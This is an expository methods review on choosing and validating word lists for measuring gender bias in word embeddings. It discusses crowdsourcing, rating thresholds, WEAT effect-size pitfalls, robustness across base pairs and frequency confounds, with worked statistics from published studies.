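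The participants had trouble mainly with remembering words. King and colleagues point out that nearly all of the words were easy to recognise as relevant once someone had suggested them. They also cite psychological research showing that seeing more than a few words from a set makes it harder to recall the rest. Someone who tries to extend a published list from memory may therefore miss obvious additions. It is probably better to have a computer propose many candidates and then choose among them, as King and colleagues recommend. The WordNet search worked in much the same way, since nobody had to think of "filly" or "dowry" unaided.

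### Hand choice and its alternatives

The best argument for choosing words by hand is that a person can notice problems a program would miss. Someone can see that "mating" isn't gender-specific, or that "mom" doesn't belong in a list for domestic work. A person who knows the text can also choose words that suit it. In US court decisions, for example, "master" appears in similar contexts to "employer" and "foreman", so it could belong on a list of employment words. A list made for modern news articles would probably leave it out.

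Using an existing list also makes studies easier to compare. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) treats the WEAT lists as a dataset of ten tests and extends them to other languages. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) uses WEAT words in short sentences, such as "T likes A", to test a newer kind of language model, because experiments had already found human bias with those words. If each study used new words, it would be hard to tell whether a different result came from the model or from the list.

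However, studies that share a list also share its faults. If ten studies use the same unpleasant words, their agreement is not independent evidence that those words represent unpleasantness well. Antoniak and Mimno observe that researchers adopt some lists "simply because they have been used in prior published work". There is good reason to include an old list for comparison, but prior use is a weak reason to rely on that list alone.

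Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, objects that word lists depend on researchers' intuitions. Baker Gillis tested 6.7 million US court decisions for bias, using eight employment words from Caliskan and colleagues and gender words from Garg and colleagues. The score was −0.03, a slight lean away from women. Using only some of the words changed it to 0.013, a slight lean toward women. Both scores are small compared with the standard deviation of 0.07 across the 20,000 most common words. The change of sign therefore shows that Baker Gillis found no clear bias with these lists, but not necessarily that the lists were bad.

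Baker Gillis then took words from the court decisions themselves. A program compared sentences about men with sentences about women and found the 250 words most typical of each. Baker Gillis sorted these 500 words into themes, including employment and family. The new employment words leaned away from women much more strongly, with a score of −0.19, while the family words leaned toward women, with a score of 0.22.

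Baker Gillis considers this method better than the borrowed lists, partly because its results were more consistent. But every employment word came from the 250 words most typical of sentences about men, and every family word from the 250 most typical of sentences about women. The method selected words for being gendered and then measured how gendered they were, so a strong result was almost inevitable. An employment word that was equally common in both kinds of sentence could not be included. The score is useful for describing the most gendered vocabulary in the court decisions, but it overstates how strongly employment words as a whole are associated with men.

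Choosing words by hand is open to a similar abuse, since a researcher can try several words and keep those that give the desired result. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) raises this objection to WEAT and concludes that the test is better suited to confirming biases already known from psychology than to discovering new ones. Borrowing a list reduces the risk, because the researcher can't adjust the individual words. But Antoniak and Mimno's collection alone contains 178 published lists, so a researcher can still try several and report the most convenient one. Borrowing protects against this much better if the researcher commits to a list before seeing any scores.

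## Asking a crowd to supply or rate the words

Researchers who don't want to rely on one person's memory and judgment can ask many people either to produce words that fit a concept (elicitation) or to judge words that someone else has already chosen (crowd rating). Both are called crowdsourcing, but only elicitation can turn up a word the researcher never thought of, because raters can only accept or reject the words they see.

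Bolukbasi and colleagues used both methods and compared them to testing a search engine for recall (does it find everything relevant?) and precision (is what it finds relevant?). Either method requires a series of decisions:

| Step | Elicitation | Crowd rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People who know the language and culture in question | The same, with enough people for every word |
| Question | Name the concept, with or without examples | Show a word and ask how well it fits |
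| Scale | None; people write freely, often with a minimum number of words | Yes or no, a choice of categories, or a numbered scale |
| Threshold | Keep words that enough people suggest | Keep words with enough votes or a high enough average |
| Agreement | How many people suggest the same word | A statistic that compares raters, such as the intraclass correlation |

### What the crowd did in 2016

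Two later descriptions of the crowd's part in the 2016 study are not quite right. Mirzaev and colleagues mention the study as a case of having the word sets "evaluated by a crowd", which could suggest that workers approved the base pairs. Hu and Strout (2018), in *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, write that the researchers asked the crowd only for stereotypes about occupations.

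The workers were based in the United States and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one questionnaire, the researchers asked each worker for at least ten words in each of four categories: words associated with males by definition, females by definition, males by stereotype and females by stereotype. They used the most frequent suggestions to form the two sets of 100 words, one definitional and one stereotyped, on which they tested "she" and "he".

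The researchers ran the same test on all ten base pairs, which they had listed themselves. "Daughter" and "son" matched the workers' labels for 93% of the definitional words and 91% of the stereotyped ones, slightly better than the pronouns' 92% and 89%. "Female" and "male" matched 84% and 75%, and "Mary" and "John" matched only 75% of the definitional words. The researchers kept all ten pairs, so the crowd's labels did not change the list.

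Guessing would give 50%, so even the weakest pairs did fairly well. Still, "female" and "male" did worst on stereotypes, which is odd because they are the plainest names for the two groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that both words lean female in this embedding, and speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" are the cause.

The questionnaire also gave workers examples, which were "pink", "sewing", "caring", "sassy" and "nurse" for female stereotypes and "football", "janitor" and "cocky" for male ones. The paper uses two of these, "sewing" and "football", to illustrate the stereotyped words that workers supplied. Workers may have repeated the examples or thought of similar words, such as other sports, so the most frequent suggestions may partly reflect the prompt. The questionnaire also asked for "a variety of creative answers", which may have discouraged some workers from writing the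 most obvious words.

In a separate task, ten workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, which gave it a score from 0 to 10. The scores had a moderate rank correlation (0.51) with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he" in the embedding, and some of the disagreement may come from having only ten ratings per word. Bolukbasi and colleagues say they chose occupations for this task because people find them easy to interpret. Hu and Strout quote this explanation as if it applied to the elicitation, which probably accounts for their mistake.

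Garg and colleagues later used these scores to test whether the embedding reflects more than who does which job. They found that its gender associations matched the crowd's stereotypes more closely than they matched actual employment. Occupations that the crowd considered more female than workforce figures would predict also tended to lean further towards women in the embedding. Garg and colleagues used the ratings as an outside check on a measure, not to choose the words on the list.

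Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues did get a working list from the crowd in an earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016). They asked workers for words likely to reflect gender stereotypes and collected 438. They used 350 to train a program that removes gender associations and the other 88 to test it. Before the correction, the variance of the 88 words along the line from "he" to "she" was 0.02, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen background words, so the crowd's words were spread about twice as widely. This suggests that the workers' words fit the concept. But like Baker Gillis's employment words, a list chosen for being gendered would exaggerate the bias of ordinary vocabulary.

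### How the question shapes the answers

Hu and Strout's experiment is useful evidence about how to word a questionnaire. They paid Mechanical Turk workers five cents to suggest three stereotypes that might bias a collection of photographs. In the first questionnaire, workers had to file each suggestion under race, gender, class or "other". The overwhelming majority of suggestions fell under the three named categories. Many were also vague, 16% of the 522 answers were shorter than three words, and one worker entered "NO IDEA" three times.

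The second questionnaire dropped the categories, listed some obvious stereotypes to avoid, and asked for situations that a photograph could show, each with a brief explanation. Only 5.4% of the answers were now that short. The average time rose from 188 to 377 seconds, though writing the explanations would itself have added time. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell which improved the answers. But the first round is a good reason to avoid naming categories unless the researcher wants the answers to stay inside them. Someone who asks only for "women's jobs" won't find out whether the crowd has stronger stereotypes about hobbies.

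*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) warns that raters asked about a particular stereotype may interpret words in a way that confirms it. The study therefore showed US workers three words, such as "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman", and asked them to pick the best match from an average of 8.1 groups of first names. The most popular choice matched the embedding's association 65% of the time, compared with about one time in eight for guessing. Because the question never stated a stereotype, this agreement is harder to attribute to suggestion.

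### How many votes are enough

Suppose ten raters vote on whether a word fits a concept, and the researcher keeps every word with five or more votes. If only 30% of people would endorse a certain word, it should fail. But ten people are a small sample, and by luck the word may get more votes than it deserves. If the raters vote independently, the chance that it gets through is:

P(5 or more votes) = the sum of C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k) for k from 5 to 10 ≈ 0.15

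If ten randomly chosen raters vote on each word and five yes votes are enough to accept it, a word that only 30% of people would endorse passes 15% of the time. Requiring six votes cuts that to 5%, but it also rejects more good words. A word that 70% of people would endorse passes 95% of the time with a threshold of five and 85% with a threshold of six.

The quality of the final list also depends on the candidates. If a researcher starts with 400 words that 30% of people endorse and 100 that 70% endorse, a threshold of five votes lets through about 60 of the first group and 95 of the second. Most people would then reject nearly four in ten words on the list. With a threshold of six, that share falls to about 18%. More raters would also help. If 30 people voted on each word and the researcher required 15 votes, a word that 30% of people endorse would pass less than 2% of the time.

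In the 2016 study, changing the threshold by one vote noticeably changes how many analogies count as stereotypes. Besides occupations, workers rated 150 analogies that a program had generated from the embedding, such as "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry". Bolukbasi and colleagues report that five or more of the ten workers considered 29 of them (19%) stereotypes. However, the ratings in their appendix show 29 analogies with six or more votes and another nine with exactly five, so the total at their stated threshold would be 38, or 25%.

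### When raters reject nothing

Some researchers set a threshold that every candidate word passes. *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* (2022) tested whether general words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", lie closer to words for men than to words for women. Its supplement describes in unusual detail how the researchers built their lists. They started from the gender dictionaries in LIWC, removed words they considered too narrow, such as "aunt", and added synonyms and related words from WordNet. That gave them 28 words for people, 32 for men and 33 for women.

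Six trained coders who didn't know the hypotheses then rated how well each word fitted its concept, from 1 (not a good fit) to 9 (a good fit). The panel was too small to be called a crowd, but the method is the same. No word averaged below the midpoint of the scale, so the researchers kept all 93. The lowest averages were 5.17 for "citizenry" and 5.33 for "fella". A cut-off of 6 would have removed five words, and one of 7 would have removed sixteen.

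The coders also suggested words, and the researchers added "beings", "group" and "femme", the three that at least two coders had named. They then filled in missing counterparts, such as "schoolgirls" to match "schoolboys". The supplement gives the number of these as seven but lists eight, and the final totals of 30, 36 and 38 words only add up with eight. Eleven of the 104 words therefore never received a rating. Most of them are hard to object to (such as "womens" and "guys"), but raters did not validate the whole list.

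The ratings are decent evidence that the 93 words fit their concepts, at least in the opinion of six people, but no evidence that the lists cover those concepts. The coders never saw "aunt", for example, so their scores, however high, can't show whether the researchers were right to leave it out.

Asking people for words gives some evidence about coverage, because repeated answers suggest that they are running out of new ones. Good–Turing, a standard statistical estimate, divides the number of words that came up only once by the total number of answers to approximate the chance that the next answer will be new. For King and colleagues' Obamacare keywords, that is about 98 out of 344, so about 28% of further answers would probably have been new. A researcher with a figure that high should keep asking. But even a low figure would show only that people had run out of words they could easily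 recall in response to that question.

### What agreement statistics leave out

The six coders' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.65, which the researchers call moderate consistency. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the words rather than from disagreement and noise among the raters. It is 1 when the raters agree on every word's score and the scores differ between words.

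Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotypically thinking*, reported a much higher figure, 0.98, for ratings of 240 Polish nouns. But theirs describes the average of many raters, which is more stable than one person's rating. The two are related by a simple formula, where r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

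With about 28 raters per word, an R of 0.98 corresponds to an r of about 0.64 for a single rater. It's unclear from the supplement whether the 2022 figure of 0.65 describes a single coder or the average of all six. If it describes a single coder, the two groups agreed about equally well. If it describes the average, the figure for one coder is only about 0.24.

The choice of candidate words also affects the agreement statistic. The 2022 coders rated words that were nearly all good fits, which left little variation between words for them to agree on. Jankowiak and colleagues excluded words with several meanings and had three native speakers sort the nouns in advance into 60 feminine, 60 masculine and 120 neutral ones. High agreement is not surprising when the candidates include clear cases such as "doll" and "gun". It shows that people can tell these words apart, but not that they would agree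 about the words the researchers left out.

A rule that requires unanimity has a different drawback, because it can reject words that most people consider stereotypical. In another part of the 2022 study, three coders judged each of 538 personality traits, and the researchers labelled a trait as stereotypical only if all three agreed, which happened for 145 traits. If each coder had a 30% chance of calling a certain trait feminine, all three would do so less than 3% of the time, so the rule keeps out weak cases. But at 70% they would all agree only 34% of the time. "Compassionate" was labelled feminine and "ambitious" masculine, but "kind" and "competitive" received no label. The traits that passed are probably good examples of gender stereotypes, but the ones that failed are a poor choice for a list of neutral words.

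### Two dictionaries, opposite answers

In *Transcending the "Male Code"*, Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023) compared a crowd-rated word list with one made by researchers. They counted masculine and feminine words in MASSIVE and ReDial, two collections of English text used to train virtual assistants. MASSIVE contains requests, such as questions about the weather, and ReDial contains conversations in which people recommend films to each other.

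Roberts and Utych (2020) built their dictionary for *Linking Gender, Language, and Partisanship* by having 175 Mechanical Turk workers rate words from an existing collection of emotional vocabulary on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. Their loose cut-offs count a word as feminine at 3 or below and masculine at 5 or above, and their strict ones require less than 2.5 or more than 5.5. To study job advertisements, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) instead compiled a dictionary by hand from published word lists.

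| Text | Dictionary | Masculine words | Feminine words | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | Crowd-rated, loose | 93 | 79 | 54.1% |
| MASSIVE | Crowd-rated, strict | 9 | 3 | 75.0% |
| MASSIVE | Made by researchers | 13 | 74 | 14.9% |
| ReDial | Crowd-rated, loose | 1,696 | 10,724 | 13.7% |
| ReDial | Crowd-rated, strict | 989 | 831 | 54.3% |
| ReDial | Made by researchers | 91 | 4,237 | 2.1% |

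The two dictionaries produced opposite results on MASSIVE. On ReDial, both indicated that the text leans feminine when the crowd-rated dictionary used its loose cut-offs, but the strict cut-offs reversed that dictionary's result.

A few common words explain most of this. The crowd-rated dictionary counts "love" and "hope" as feminine, and the two make up 9,490 of the 10,724 feminine words it found in ReDial. People discussing films mostly use "love" to state a preference, as in "I do love scary movies". Without those two words, the masculine share would be 58%. The result changes so much under the strict cut-offs because they exclude both words. In the other dictionary, "kind" accounts for 3,801 of the 4,237 feminine words, nearly always in phrases such as "what kind of movie".

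Both dictionaries failed because nobody had judged the words as people use them in these texts, so the comparison doesn't show whether crowds or researchers choose words better. The raters may well have been right that "love" sounds feminine by itself, and Gaucher and colleagues had reason to treat "kind" as feminine in a job advertisement. A researcher can reduce the problem by showing raters each word in sentences from the text under study.

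Seaborn and colleagues read the texts and removed 44 ambiguous words, including "love", "kind" and "warm". Both texts then leaned masculine, with 54 masculine words to 12 feminine ones in MASSIVE and 1,344 to 1,128 in ReDial. The removals look sensible, but the researchers made them after seeing the first results, and the MASSIVE figure rests on only 66 words in a text of about 114,000. "Dog", which the dictionary counts as masculine, accounts for 25 of the 54 masculine words in MASSIVE. Those 25 are weak evidence of a masculine bias in the commands, since people may be asking about their pets.

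### Who the raters are

A rating reflects the views of a particular group of people at a particular time. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 English words, including how strongly people associate each word with male or female behaviour. Each word has about 33 ratings, far more than the ten per occupation in 2016. Separate meanings of 379 ambiguous words, such as "bank (money)" and "bank (river)", have their own ratings. But all 829 raters came from the University of Glasgow community, 72% were women, and their average age was under 22. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the averages more precise but no more representative of English speakers.

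There is evidence that different groups rate words differently. In Jankowiak and colleagues' Polish study, women gave the stereotypically feminine nouns an average femininity rating of 5.54 out of 7, and men gave them 5.24. With a cut-off of 5.5, the average feminine noun would be accepted if only women rated it and rejected if only men did. Women also rated the masculine nouns as more masculine than men did, but the two groups agreed about the neutral nouns. These differences are modest, so they would mainly affect words near a cut-off. The study excluded non-binary and transgender people, so it provides no evidence about how they would rate the words.

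The raters' politics may matter too. Roberts and Utych found that Republican men were the most likely to rate words as more masculine. They used the dictionary built from the ratings to compare the language of Republican and Democratic presidents, so the party mix of the raters could influence which words count as masculine in that comparison.

Recruiting from the same website doesn't guarantee the same kind of crowd. Hu and Strout cite two 2010 surveys of Mechanical Turk workers. In one, about 75% of the workers lived in the United States. In the other, 39% did, and 46% lived in India. Limiting a task to US workers, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, controls only for country. Nobody can recruit people from 1900, so a historian who studies old newspapers has to rely on other evidence of what their readers thought.

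Crowds can also put their stereotypes into a list meant to measure something else, as with "mom" in Empath's list for domestic work. Antoniak and Mimno also cite a published list for ugliness that contains "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled". A test that used this list to see whether a text describes older people as ugly would find an association partly because "wrinkled" is a word about age. It helps to ask raters what their society believes, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and then to label the list accordingly. They asked about stereotypes rather than workers' own biases, partly because they thought people would be more comfortable answering.

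### Language models as raters

Researchers have begun to ask language models for the same ratings. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave eight models the instructions that human raters had received for the Glasgow words. They recorded the number each model gave and also calculated an average from the probabilities it assigned to each point on the scale. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 6, 0.3 to a 5 and 0.1 to a 4, the average is 5.5. These averages usually matched human ratings better than the single numbers did.

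The models' ratings generally matched people's less closely for gender than for how pleasant, concrete or familiar a word is. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did best overall, and Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, also did well on gender. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better. *Machine individuality* (2026) gives models 14 sets of ratings to reproduce, including the Glasgow gender scale, and tries to separate real differences in how they judge words from response bias, such as a preference for certain numbers. The distinction matters for building lists because a model that tends to give high numbers would put more words above a fixed cut-off.

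Even close agreement between a model's ratings and people's would be hard to interpret, because the Glasgow ratings are freely available online and the model may have been trained on some of them. A good test would use words without published ratings. Asking one model the same question 33 times also can't replace asking 33 people, because repeated answers show how consistent the model is, not how much a population disagrees.

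A more serious problem when the list is meant for measuring bias is that language models learn from text, so their ratings can reflect the same associations the researcher wants to measure. If a model rates "nurse" as feminine because the word often appears near "she", and the researcher then finds that "nurse" lies close to "she" in an embedding of similar text, the finding adds little to the rating. Human raters have also learned from text, but they have other experience to draw on, and a researcher can find out who they are.

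Models are probably more useful for finding candidates than for approving them. A model can rate tens of thousands of words for little money, so nobody has to start from a short list of obvious ones. People can then rate the words the model selected, along with a random sample of the words it rejected. If the model rejects 10,000 words and people accept 4 out of a random 200 of them, it has probably missed about 200 suitable words. That estimate is rough because it rests on only four accepted words, but it is direct evidence about coverage, which ratings of the selected words alone can't provide.

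## Checking the result against other reasonable lists

Ratings can show that the words on a list fit a concept, but other words might fit it just as well and give a different result. A researcher can check for this by applying the same measure to the same text with different words and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

The researcher first has to decide what would count as a failure. The claim "occupations lean male in this newspaper" fails if the score changes sign, and "this newspaper is more biased than that one" fails if the two newspapers' scores change order. An exact score such as 0.08 will move with almost any new word, so a small change means little. The new words have to belong to the population the old ones stood for. If "sewing" replaces "surgeon" in a list of occupations, a different score shows only that the list now covers something else.

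### Contrived words and single-word lists

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* how easily someone could manipulate WEAT through the choice of words. They compared pairs of words unrelated to gender, such as "door" and "curtain", using a single word in each of the four lists.

| Target words | Attribute words | Difference in scores | Effect size | p-value |
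|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |

"Door" is more male than "curtain" when gender is measured with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when it is measured with "man" and "woman". Both results have the largest possible effect size and a p-value of 0.

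Neither number could have come out much differently. Call the scores of the two target words s₁ and s₂. Their mean lies halfway between them, so each is |s₁ − s₂|/2 away from it, and that distance is also their population standard deviation:

effect size = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

"Dog" and "cat" therefore get an effect size of 2 even though their scores differ by only 0.001. The p-value is just as uninformative. Two target words can be split in only two ways, the original and its reverse, so p has to be 0 or 0.5. Adding attribute words would not help, because the problem comes from having only one target word on each side.

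Ethayarajh and colleagues call the result for "girlish" and "boyish" inconclusive because its p-value is 0.5. But the negative score means that "door" leans further towards "boyish" than "curtain" does. This agrees with the result for "masculine" and "feminine", so "door" is the more male word under two of the three pairs.

They also picked the attribute words to produce these contradictions, and another of their tests contrasts "woman" with "masculine", which few researchers would treat as opposites. The examples are good evidence that a dishonest researcher could get almost any result from single words, but they don't show how often honestly chosen words give conflicting results.

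### Ten ordinary base pairs

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested honest choices. They took the ten base pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues and used each pair separately to score 320 professions in the Google News embedding. They repeated this with three scoring rules:

- The cosine difference subtracts a word's cosine with one member of the pair from its cosine with the other. With a single pair, they treat direct bias and the WEAT score as this same rule.
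- RIPA (relational inner product association), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed as a replacement for WEAT, measures how far a word's vector extends along the line between the two group words. It doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector.
- The neighbourhood measure takes the 100 nearest neutral words and compares how many lean female with how many lean male.

Zhang and colleagues used kappa to measure whether the ten pairs agreed on if a profession leans male or female. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.45 for the cosine difference, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood measure. If male and female leans are about equally common, a kappa of 0.45 means that two pairs disagree about just over a quarter of the professions, and 0.29 means just over a third. With RIPA, for example, "surgeon" leans male for she–he and female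 for woman–man.

If a word's score is close to zero, a trivial change can flip its sign, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the changes. They compared each change with the standard deviation of the scores of 48,088 common words across all ten pairs. Depending on the rule, an average of 66% to 71% of switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation. Two scores drawn at random from a normal distribution would differ by that much only about 48% of the time. The changes are clearly not small, although professions probably have larger scores than ordinary words, which would explain part of the gap.

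The results also count against Ethayarajh and colleagues' claim that replacing man–woman with king–queen would have a negligible effect on RIPA, provided that the two pairs differ in roughly the same direction. In the Google News embedding, the swap reversed the direction of bias for 91 of the 320 professions. The choice of pair mattered more than the choice between RIPA and the cosine difference. These two formulas had an average kappa of 0.83 when they used the same pair, far above the agreement between different pairs under either formula.

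Small changes in the form of a word also affected the results. The cosine difference with she–he classified "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. Results from gal–guy and Gal–Guy showed almost no agreement beyond chance (0.03), though those from she–he and She–He agreed fairly well (0.65).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the measured "bias" is an artifact of the measures. That may be too strong, because some of the variation could reflect real differences in the text. "Gal" and "guy" are informal, while "mother" and "father" concern family life, so a profession could lean female on one pair and male on the other without either measurement being wrong. For a study of parents, mother–father is the right pair and its disagreement with gal–guy doesn't matter, but a study of women and men in general needs more than one pair.

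The word pair that looks most neutral can also be less useful than others. Zhang and colleagues checked the scores against 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as masculine or feminine, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". When they used the cosine difference, woman–man matched those labels hardly better than chance (0.07), while mother–father matched them best (0.45).

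### How far averaging helps

Real studies usually combine several words, so results from single pairs overstate the problem. The ten pairs point in related directions, with an average cosine of 0.5, compared with 0 for randomly chosen words. We can use this similarity to estimate how much averaging would help.

Suppose other reasonable pairs are related in the same way, and two researchers each average k different pairs. The formula that relates one rater's reliability to that of a whole panel also gives the expected cosine between their two directions:

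0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1)) = k / (k + 1)

The cosine similarity between two directions is 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) when each comes from a single word pair, and 0.91 (about 25 degrees) when each is an average of ten pairs. If word vectors pointed equally in all directions, two single pairs would give opposite signs to the scores of one word in three, and two averages of ten pairs would do so for about one word in seven. Real vectors are less evenly spread, so these shares are only a rough guide. But they suggest that averaging removes more than half of the disagreement, and that most of the remaining cases will be words with scores near zero.

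Averaging over target words also helps. If the scores in both target sets come from the same normal distribution, there is no real difference between the sets, but with two words in each, the WEAT effect size would be above 1 or below −1 half the time. With four words this falls to 21%, and with eight to about 5%. Eight words therefore give reasonable protection against a large effect size arising by chance, but two or three do not. In a simulation of this kind by Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, around 38% of the samples were at least as extreme as an effect size that had looked large.

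Making a list longer doesn't remove an error that its words share. If most of the words for women on a list are family words, adding more family words gives a more stable score for female relatives rather than for women in general.

Even with several words, the WEAT effect size can fall when a more stereotyped word replaces one of them. Suppose two male-leaning words each score 0.1 and two female-leaning words each score −0.1, which gives an effect size of 2. Replacing one of the female-leaning words with a word that scores −0.5 lowers the effect size to 1.63. The gap between the group means doubles, but the effect size divides that gap by the standard deviation of all the scores, which more than doubles.

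In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) report an effect size of 1.73 for the occupations "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist". It dropped to −0.09 when they replaced "sociologist" with the more stereotyped "nurse". The second figure is probably a mistake, because the formula can't give a value below 1 for lists of this size if the male-leaning words all score higher than the female-leaning ones, as they describe. They are still right that a more stereotyped list can have a smaller effect size, so anyone comparing lists should also report the plain difference between the average scores.

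### Published lists on the same text

Antoniak and Mimno compared complete lists instead of single pairs. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews on the website Goodreads portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on about 197,000 reviews of romances and 136,000 of history and biography, and measured how close six published lists of female words were to the average vector of WEAT's unpleasant words.

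The six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for history and biography. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres and others showed a much larger one, so the scholar's answer would depend on which list they borrowed.

The six lists may not all have been reasonable alternatives. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, a reproduction of the study, printed the words. One list consists mainly of pronouns and general words such as "woman" and "feminine". Another includes "nun", "widow" and "witch", which could lie close to unpleasant words because of what they mean. A third contains "nanny", "nurse", "baker" and other occupations stereotyped as female, rather than words for women. Part of the variation therefore comes from comparing lists that represent different things. The variation is still a useful warning,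 because a researcher who looked only at the label "female" could have picked any of these lists.

Antoniak and Mimno also tested whether the pairing of the words matters. They shuffled the twenty words in the ten base pairs, producing pairs such as herself–man and woman–his. In an embedding trained on New York Times articles, the original pairs had one dominant principal component, with "herself" and "she" at one end and "himself" and "his" at the other. After shuffling, no single component dominated, and "father" and "mother" appeared at the same end. A difference such as "herself" minus "man" mixes gender with grammar, so the first component need not represent gender.

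For words about social class, by contrast, shuffled pairs had a stronger first component than sensible ones such as richest–poorest. A strong first component is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept.

The way words are paired affects only some measures. WEAT averages each list separately, so shuffling the words within a list doesn't change the result. A gender direction calculated as the average of the differences between paired words also stays the same however the words are paired. Schröder and colleagues recommend this average over the first principal component, and a researcher who uses it doesn't have to defend the choice of pairs.

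Another of their checks shows whether two group lists differ enough to be worth comparing. It ranks the whole vocabulary along the line between the lists and measures the gap between the lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. One pair of female and male lists, with words such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.91, while another, with words such as "sororal" and "fraternal", scored 0.375. The nearly identical lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.05, so a bias score based on them would mean very little.

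Most of these results held up when van der Togt and colleagues repeated the work with new code. The female lists again gave inconsistent results, and shuffling again usually weakened the first component. The main exception was the finding that the first component is weaker when two lists have similar meanings. This held for Wikipedia and the New York Times, but in the Goodreads reviews the relationship almost disappeared or slightly reversed.

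### Which parts of a measure are reliable

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about words. They used 23 base pairs, two training algorithms and three collections of text: Wikipedia articles and the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians. Because training starts from random numbers, they trained 32 embeddings for each combination of text and algorithm.

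| What changed | Agreement between the scores |
|---|---|
| The random starting numbers | Acceptable for most words and pairs, but worse for rare words |
| The base pairs | Mostly acceptable |
| The test words within a concept | Mostly acceptable, but dependent on the text |
| The scoring rule | Low |

This result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues because the two studies addressed different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one pair could replace another. Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable the total or average of all the pairs is, and counted 0.7 as acceptable. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between two pairs is only about 0.09, so the average of many pairs can be fairly stable even when individual pairs often disagree. For a concept with eight test words, an average correlation of about 0.23 is enough.

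The low agreement between scoring rules may look worse than it is because the rules use different scales. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a typical spread was 0.053 for the cosine difference and 0.431 for the neighbourhood measure. Du and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between the rules' scores for test words, which suggests that the rules mostly agree about which words lean further than others.

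The consistency of some lists' scores depended noticeably on the text. WEAT's eight mathematical words gave consistent scores on AskScience, but on AskHistorians their consistency was low and varied greatly with the algorithm and scoring rule. The list includes "numbers" and "addition", and historians probably write about the numbers of soldiers in a battle, or use the phrase "in addition", more often than they discuss arithmetic. Researchers therefore need to retest a list on each new text, even if it worked well on another.

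Schröder and colleagues tested how much bias scores change when half of the test words are removed. They trained 330 versions of the language model BERT with different gender biases and scored 258 occupations in each. They then drew a random half of the occupations 100 times and compared each new score with the score for the full list. The average change was 0.0018 of the scale's range for direct bias and 0.0397 for WEAT, or about 0.16 on WEAT's scale of −2 to 2.

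Dividing by the full scale makes direct bias look more stable than it is, because real scores use only a small part of the range from 0 to 1. Half of this list is still 129 words, far more than most lists contain. For a simple average such as direct bias, the score from eight randomly chosen occupations would typically differ from the full-list score by nearly six times as much as the score from a random half.

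A bias result can depend more on the sentence templates than on the word list. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested models that fill in a missing word in a sentence, first with 94 pairs of gendered words and then with seven common ones. With the shorter list, the bias scores fell and a couple of results lost significance, but the overall findings hardly changed. The templates mattered much more, since bias appeared with one type but not with another.

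### Word frequency as a confounder

A new list may give a different result because its words are rarer, not because they mean something different. For example, "chairwoman" and "stateswoman" are reasonable words for women, but they appear far less often than "she" and "mother".

Word frequency can affect a cosine even when there is no association. Ethayarajh and colleagues show this for word2vec and GloVe, where the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2, and its dot product with each of two group words is also 2. If the group words' vectors have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2/(2 × 5) = 0.2, so the neutral word seems to lean towards the first group by 0.05. They note that this often goes unnoticed for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts. Pleasant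 and unpleasant words on a list are not necessarily equally common.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its normal neighbours. No pair of words should then have been closer than any other, but the cosine similarities still depended on how common the words were, and very frequent words tended to lie close together.

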